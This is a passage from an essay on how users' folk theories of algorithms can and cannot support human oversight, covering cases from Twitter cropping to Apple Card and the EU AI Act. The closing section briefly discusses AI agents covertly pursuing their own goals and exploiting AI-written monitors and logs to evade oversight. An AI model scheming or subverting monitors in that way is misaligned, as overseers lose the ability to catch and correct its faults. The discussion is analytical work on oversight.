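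Finding out what X had recorded about him took much longer. In a separate case under data protection law, X withheld large parts of its internal moderation notes as trade secrets, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received only about 10% of his data. In April 2026 an appeal court upheld his right to see the rest, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply.

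Leerssen warns that users whose posts merely rank lower may be unable to prove it in court. He thinks they will need regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data.

### Two older complaints about bias

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a Canadian doctoral student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. Twitter's software cropped large pictures around the point where it predicted people would look first. Other users concluded that the software favoured white faces and began testing it. The programmer Tony Arcieri made tall images with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom, even when Arcieri swapped the colours of their ties.

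Arcieri's test was good at ruling out explanations such as position, but rearranging the same two portraits could show him only how the software treated those two. Twitter's researchers compared many pairs of celebrities. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) found a modest racial bias, which the company summarised as a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people. The company also found an 8% departure in favour of women.

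If 4% means that the white face won 54 of every 100 pairings, a user who tried one pair had a 54% chance of seeing the white face win, against 50% with fair software. A reliable test would have needed about 1,200 different pairs. The users were right about the direction of the bias, but their most striking examples made it look much larger than it was. Yee and colleagues also found a design fault that did not depend on race. Because the software cropped around the single highest-scoring point, a tiny difference in score could cut one person out of the picture.

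In 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most photographs on phones and offered prizes to outsiders who could find further biases in its cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces one feature at a time and found that making a face younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned tended to raise the score the algorithm gave it. He could run this experiment because Twitter had released the code.

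The Apple Card dispute had a different result. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap in his household. Staff could not explain the decisions, and Hansson concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not consider gender.

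New York's financial regulator examined the outcomes of nearly 400,000 Apple Card applications as well as the inputs to those decisions. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, and men and women with similar credit records generally received similar terms. A wife who uses a card on her husband's account may have a much thinner credit record than he does, although couples had assumed that sharing their finances gave them the same standing with a lender. The gaps in credit limits did exist, and the regulator criticised the poor customer service. Because the regulator compared people with similar credit records, its analysis did not measure any disadvantage that women suffered in building those records.

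### Why users find the fault before the cause

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) argues that users can find problems that professional auditors miss, whether or not they understand the algorithm. Users encounter the system in situations that its testers never thought of. Madland could see that his colleague was missing without knowing how Twitter cropped pictures. Finding the cause usually requires comparisons that a user can't make, such as running the old and new software side by side.

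| Case | What users noticed | What many suspected | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2026 | Failed videos, zero views, a blocked name | Political censorship | The company blames an outage; no public finding on the blocked name |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Lower reach for women | Ranking by gender | Unresolved; the company denies using gender |
| Claude, 2025 | Worse answers | Deliberate cuts in quality | Three bugs, by the company's account |
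| Claude, 2026 | Worse programming help | Deliberate cuts in quality | A deliberate cut in default reasoning, a bug and a harmful instruction |
| Mekić and X, 2023 | An account missing from search suggestions | A hidden restriction | Confirmed; an automated system had made a mistake |
| Twitter cropping, 2020 | Black people missing from previews | Racial bias | A modest bias, magnified by the cropping method |
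| Apple Card, 2019 | Lower credit limits for wives | Sex discrimination | Different credit records; no unlawful discrimination found |

Users' experience also affects which explanation they choose. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for harmful behaviour in algorithms. People's own encounters with social bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted the results. A woman whom colleagues have talked over for years may notice a pattern on LinkedIn that its engineers would miss, but she may also blame bias when her reach falls for some other reason.

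Working together helped the participants make sense of what they found. This may work less well when a group forms around a hashtag that already contains the conclusion, such as #TikTokCensorship, because people who think the cause is a broken server have little reason to join.

Better tools can supply some of the missing comparisons. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses a person's ratings of a small number of online comments to estimate how they would rate many more, then shows where a moderation classifier would disagree with them. Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit a toxicity classifier. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention, such as the flagging of slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. This kind of test works because users judge the classifier's output,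 on which their opinion is evidence, and don't have to guess how the classifier works.

The seven cases in the table can't show how often users are right. Hansson and Gallop had large followings, and Mekić knew enough law to represent himself. Anthropic investigated in 2025 only when reports became frequent and persistent, and a company that investigates a complaint and finds nothing has little reason to publish a long account of it. Requests for a shadow-ban check on Reddit are a less selective sample, and very few of them came from banned accounts. Famous cases also leave out the faults that users never noticed, or that they blamed on themselves.

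## Whether folk theories are good enough for oversight

A user who complains to a company only has to notice that something is wrong. European law will expect more of people who oversee AI as part of their job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

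- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

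These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, adds in its *AI Act update* a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities. Annex III does not list the ranking of social media posts.

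Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks from a system. They propose four conditions, which they compare with the Act:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real means of changing what the system does or what follows from it | The ability to override or stop the system |
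| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see a risk and choose an action that reduces it | Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may lack | The freedom to disregard the output, and awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | Almost none |

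A folk theory mainly affects epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 calls for overseers to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input, which can matter just as much. Allegheny County's child welfare tool, for example, had a fault in its input and treated some records as zeros.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight among people who see different things. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, while a developer watches for a decline in accuracy across many patients. A compliance officer might order the model to be retrained in response to patients' reports. To detect a fault, each of them must have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A folk theory can suggest where to look and what a sign might mean, but it can't supply information that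 the system doesn't show them.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on folk theories has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer must understand a system well enough to foresee its failures and recognise them.
2. Folk theories of opaque systems often don't provide that much understanding.
3. Ordinary use doesn't correct the theories.
4. Oversight that rests on folk theories is therefore nominal, meaning that someone is in charge on paper but does little to reduce the risk.

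The argument's premise is only that folk theories "often" fall short, so it can show at most that oversight relying on them is often oversight in name only. Even that conclusion depends on how much an overseer has to understand.

An overseer may be able to recognise a failure without knowing the mechanism behind it. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague can press the stop button without knowing why the arm moved. Sterz and colleagues therefore ask for sufficient knowledge, which allows overseers to be ignorant of some aspects of the situation.

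Many failures don't show in a single output. A risk score of 14 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine. Green adds that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Bias can be even less visible, because each rejection by a hiring tool may look reasonable even if the tool rejects too many women overall. An overseer can detect this by comparing hundreds of decisions, which requires good records more than a theory of how the tool works.

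Overseers also need to know what will happen if they intervene. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft with software that could push the nose down automatically. The pilots could feel that something was wrong, but poor training and limited information about the software made them hesitate or struggle to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A better understanding of the mechanism might have prevented the crashes, because the pilots had very little time to learn by trial and error.

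There is good evidence that folk theories often fall short. In the ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted five of the 25 rules well and did little better than chance on the rest. Experts do better in some ways, but they can know their job well without understanding the tool. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The Allegheny caseworkers, who could see some of the same records as the tool, did better.

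Expertise can also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI by practising the work that the AI now does for them. Sterz and colleagues recommend training overseers on examples of the system's errors. This should help with known errors, but it may help less with new ones.

People learn little from ordinary use when they never find out the right answer, as with the students who saw 288 imaginary patients and still believed in a useless drug. They learn more when mistakes are immediately obvious, as when a car brakes for no reason.

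Groups could in principle correct mistakes that individuals cannot. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, so voting entrenches a common mistake. And if all 11 got their opinion from the same viral post, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the post itself. Groups do better when they divide up a test than when they pool opinions, and the women on LinkedIn could have divided one up with coin tosses.

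Before an organisation acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the AI Act requires two competent people to confirm it separately. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. A second person will help if the first was careless, but much less if both share the London officers' exaggerated faith in the system. Adding people can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

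Poor understanding is only one reason oversight can be nominal. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Better folk theories of the algorithm would not have given the group that power. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

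The sceptical argument is therefore right about one important group of cases, where a failure looks like a success and nobody tells the overseer the correct answer. But it is too broad as a general rule, because people can catch visible failures with a poor theory of the algorithm or none at all.

### Rules that reassure without protecting

Green thinks oversight that doesn't work is worse than useless. He examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. Fourteen stress human discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require.

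Green argues that human oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. Officials who would not trust an algorithm to decide alone accept it if a person will check its results, and they can blame that person when the algorithm makes a mistake. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that the technology had not failed and blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet by the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the officers who used it.

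Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the case and a democratic process had approved it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before working out when it is effective. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly defends oversight as a necessary safeguard but criticises the AI Act's assumptions about people's judgement and knowledge. Green's reading of the research is also a little one-sided. He cites the apartment-price experiments as evidence that transparency makes people worse at correcting errors, but that effect almost disappeared when the researchers added a note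 that the apartment was unusual.

Another reply is that a law can require human oversight without accepting it as an excuse for bad systems. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This only partly answers Green, who argues that even reliable oversight would let the people who chose a system escape blame. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that lawmakers also hope oversight will build trust and encourage people to adopt AI. That trust is misplaced if the oversight is nominal.

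The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Green would accept human oversight if evidence supported it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for such evidence in its title. An agency could collect some by slipping cases with known errors into its employees' work and counting how many they catch. But a test before launch can't reveal faults that appear later or that nobody thought to test for, so someone still has to notice those.

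### Suspicions as hypotheses

The main argument for folk theories is that people affected by a system are well placed to notice faults its designers did not test for. A theory helps users connect separate incidents and decide what to compare. If someone with access to the system then investigates, they may find a real fault even if the theory is false, as Anthropic says it did after the complaints about Claude in 2025.

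A folk theory can justify a suspicion without verifying it. Raising a suspicion takes only an observation and a reason to think it matters. Verifying it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which usually takes records or controls that users don't have. Danny Mekić's followers could see that he was missing from X's search suggestions, but only X could confirm that his posts about a proposed law had triggered the restriction. It would be unreasonable to ignore a suspicion because the user hasn't proved it, or to treat it as a finding because thousands of people share it.

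A specific theory is more useful as a hypothesis than a vague one, even if the specific theory is false and the vague one is true. An investigator can use "X hides accounts that post about this law" to decide which accounts to compare, but can't do that with a theory that fits any feed, such as the Eye of Providence.

Gaube and colleagues' framework accommodates such suspicions, since their compliance officer acts on patients' reports. But they define oversight as a deliberate activity by people with an assigned role, so the patients inform the overseers but are not overseers themselves. The distinction matters because a company might otherwise count its users' complaints as oversight without employing anyone to read them.

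*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes a different argument, that some distrust is a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy. This could be true even if people's suspicions were usually wrong, so it is a reason to let people doubt a system without being evidence that their doubts will reveal faults.

The main objection to relying on folk theories is that false alarms take up investigators' attention and make later reports less credible. On Reddit's shadow-ban forum, only about one request in 29 came from a banned account. At ten minutes per request, a person would have needed nearly five hours, on average, to find one ban. Investigators who see so many false alarms may also stop taking real ones seriously or, as Anthropic did at first, struggle to pick them out. A false theory can also misdirect an investigation. For example, a company might check whether its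 algorithm uses gender when the problem is how it treats a style of writing.

This is a serious objection to investigating every theory, but a weaker one to collecting observations. The Reddit forum could handle its false alarms because a program did the checking. Other companies could ask users for the date, the post and what they expected to see, with the suspected cause optional, and then look for clusters. They would still miss faults that affect only a few people, or people who rarely complain.

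How strong a suspicion has to be before someone acts on it depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, M the harm from ignoring a real fault, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real fault does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is justified whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the fault has to be more likely than not. A weak folk theory can therefore justify a minor precaution without justifying an accusation or a major intervention.

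### Four people with a theory

Taking the wheel unnecessarily does little harm on most roads, while failing to take it when needed can be fatal. A theory that the car can't handle roadworks is therefore worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. A driver needs much better evidence before relying on a theory that lets her relax, such as the belief that the car avoids deer.

A good theory won't help a driver who has stopped watching. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in the United States. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for anyone to take over, so the operator still had the authority to intervene but no longer had the causal power, whatever she believed about the car. The sceptical argument therefore applies to drivers,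 but attention and warning time matter at least as much as their theories.

A caseworker can't simply choose the cautious option, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger. She often can't see that a score is wrong and gets little feedback, so the sceptical argument is most convincing in her case.

The caseworker's employer can easily correct some of her false beliefs about the tool by telling her what data it uses. It can also change what happens when she disagrees with the tool. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad result stand because they can't easily explain their objection. But the reports could be useful if someone studied them together. Twenty overrides that mention the same kind of missing record would be a good reason to check the data, even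 if several of those overrides were wrong. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. That would at least stop them from counting the caseworker's signature as proof that she checked the result.

A content creator does not oversee the feed in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because she can't change the ranking or reverse a decision. The sceptical argument has little force here, unless a platform or a regulator relies on creators to keep the system in check. The favourable argument has more force, because she knows her own posts and audience and may be among the first to notice that a filter misclassifies breast cancer advice as pornography.

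A user is badly placed to verify anything about ranking, and evidence from shadow-ban complaints suggests that many of her suspicions will be false. Reporting one takes her little effort, although investigating it takes the platform more work. Avoiding a suspect word is also easy, but it hides any mistake the filter is making. If a post matters enough, she would help oversight more by using the plain word, keeping a record of what happened and appealing if the platform removes the post.

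**A programmer supervising an agent** can verify more than any of the others. She can run the code, compare it with the previous version, and give the agent the same task again with one instruction changed. If she suspects that it mishandles dates, she can write a test in a few minutes. A false alarm takes little of her time, so she can follow up many theories that turn out to be wrong.

The volume of work makes it hard for a programmer to oversee an AI agent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not covertly pursue goals of their own. The review warns that people's capacity to check AI output is unlikely to grow as fast as the output, and that people scrutinize the output less as they come to trust it. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, four of them faulty, and the programmer has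 time to read 40. If she chooses at random and spots every fault she reads, she will catch 0.8 faults a day on average. If her theory of the agent's weaknesses leads her to changes that are three times as likely to be faulty as the rest, she will catch about 1.7. The theory roughly doubles the number she catches, but she still misses more than half of the faults, and those will tend to be of kinds her theory doesn't cover.

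Automatic tests can cover the changes she doesn't read, if they are independent of the agent. According to the same review, if AI systems help to write the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI, an attacker or a misbehaving system could exploit the oversight itself. Even without an attack or misbehavior, an agent that misinterprets a requirement may write a test with the same error, and the faulty code will pass. Gaube and colleagues doubt that people can oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, and suggest setting limits on what the agents can do before anyone deploys them. A programmer who can't read everything could, for instance, deny the agent access to customer data, which would protect the data even if her theory of the agent were wrong.
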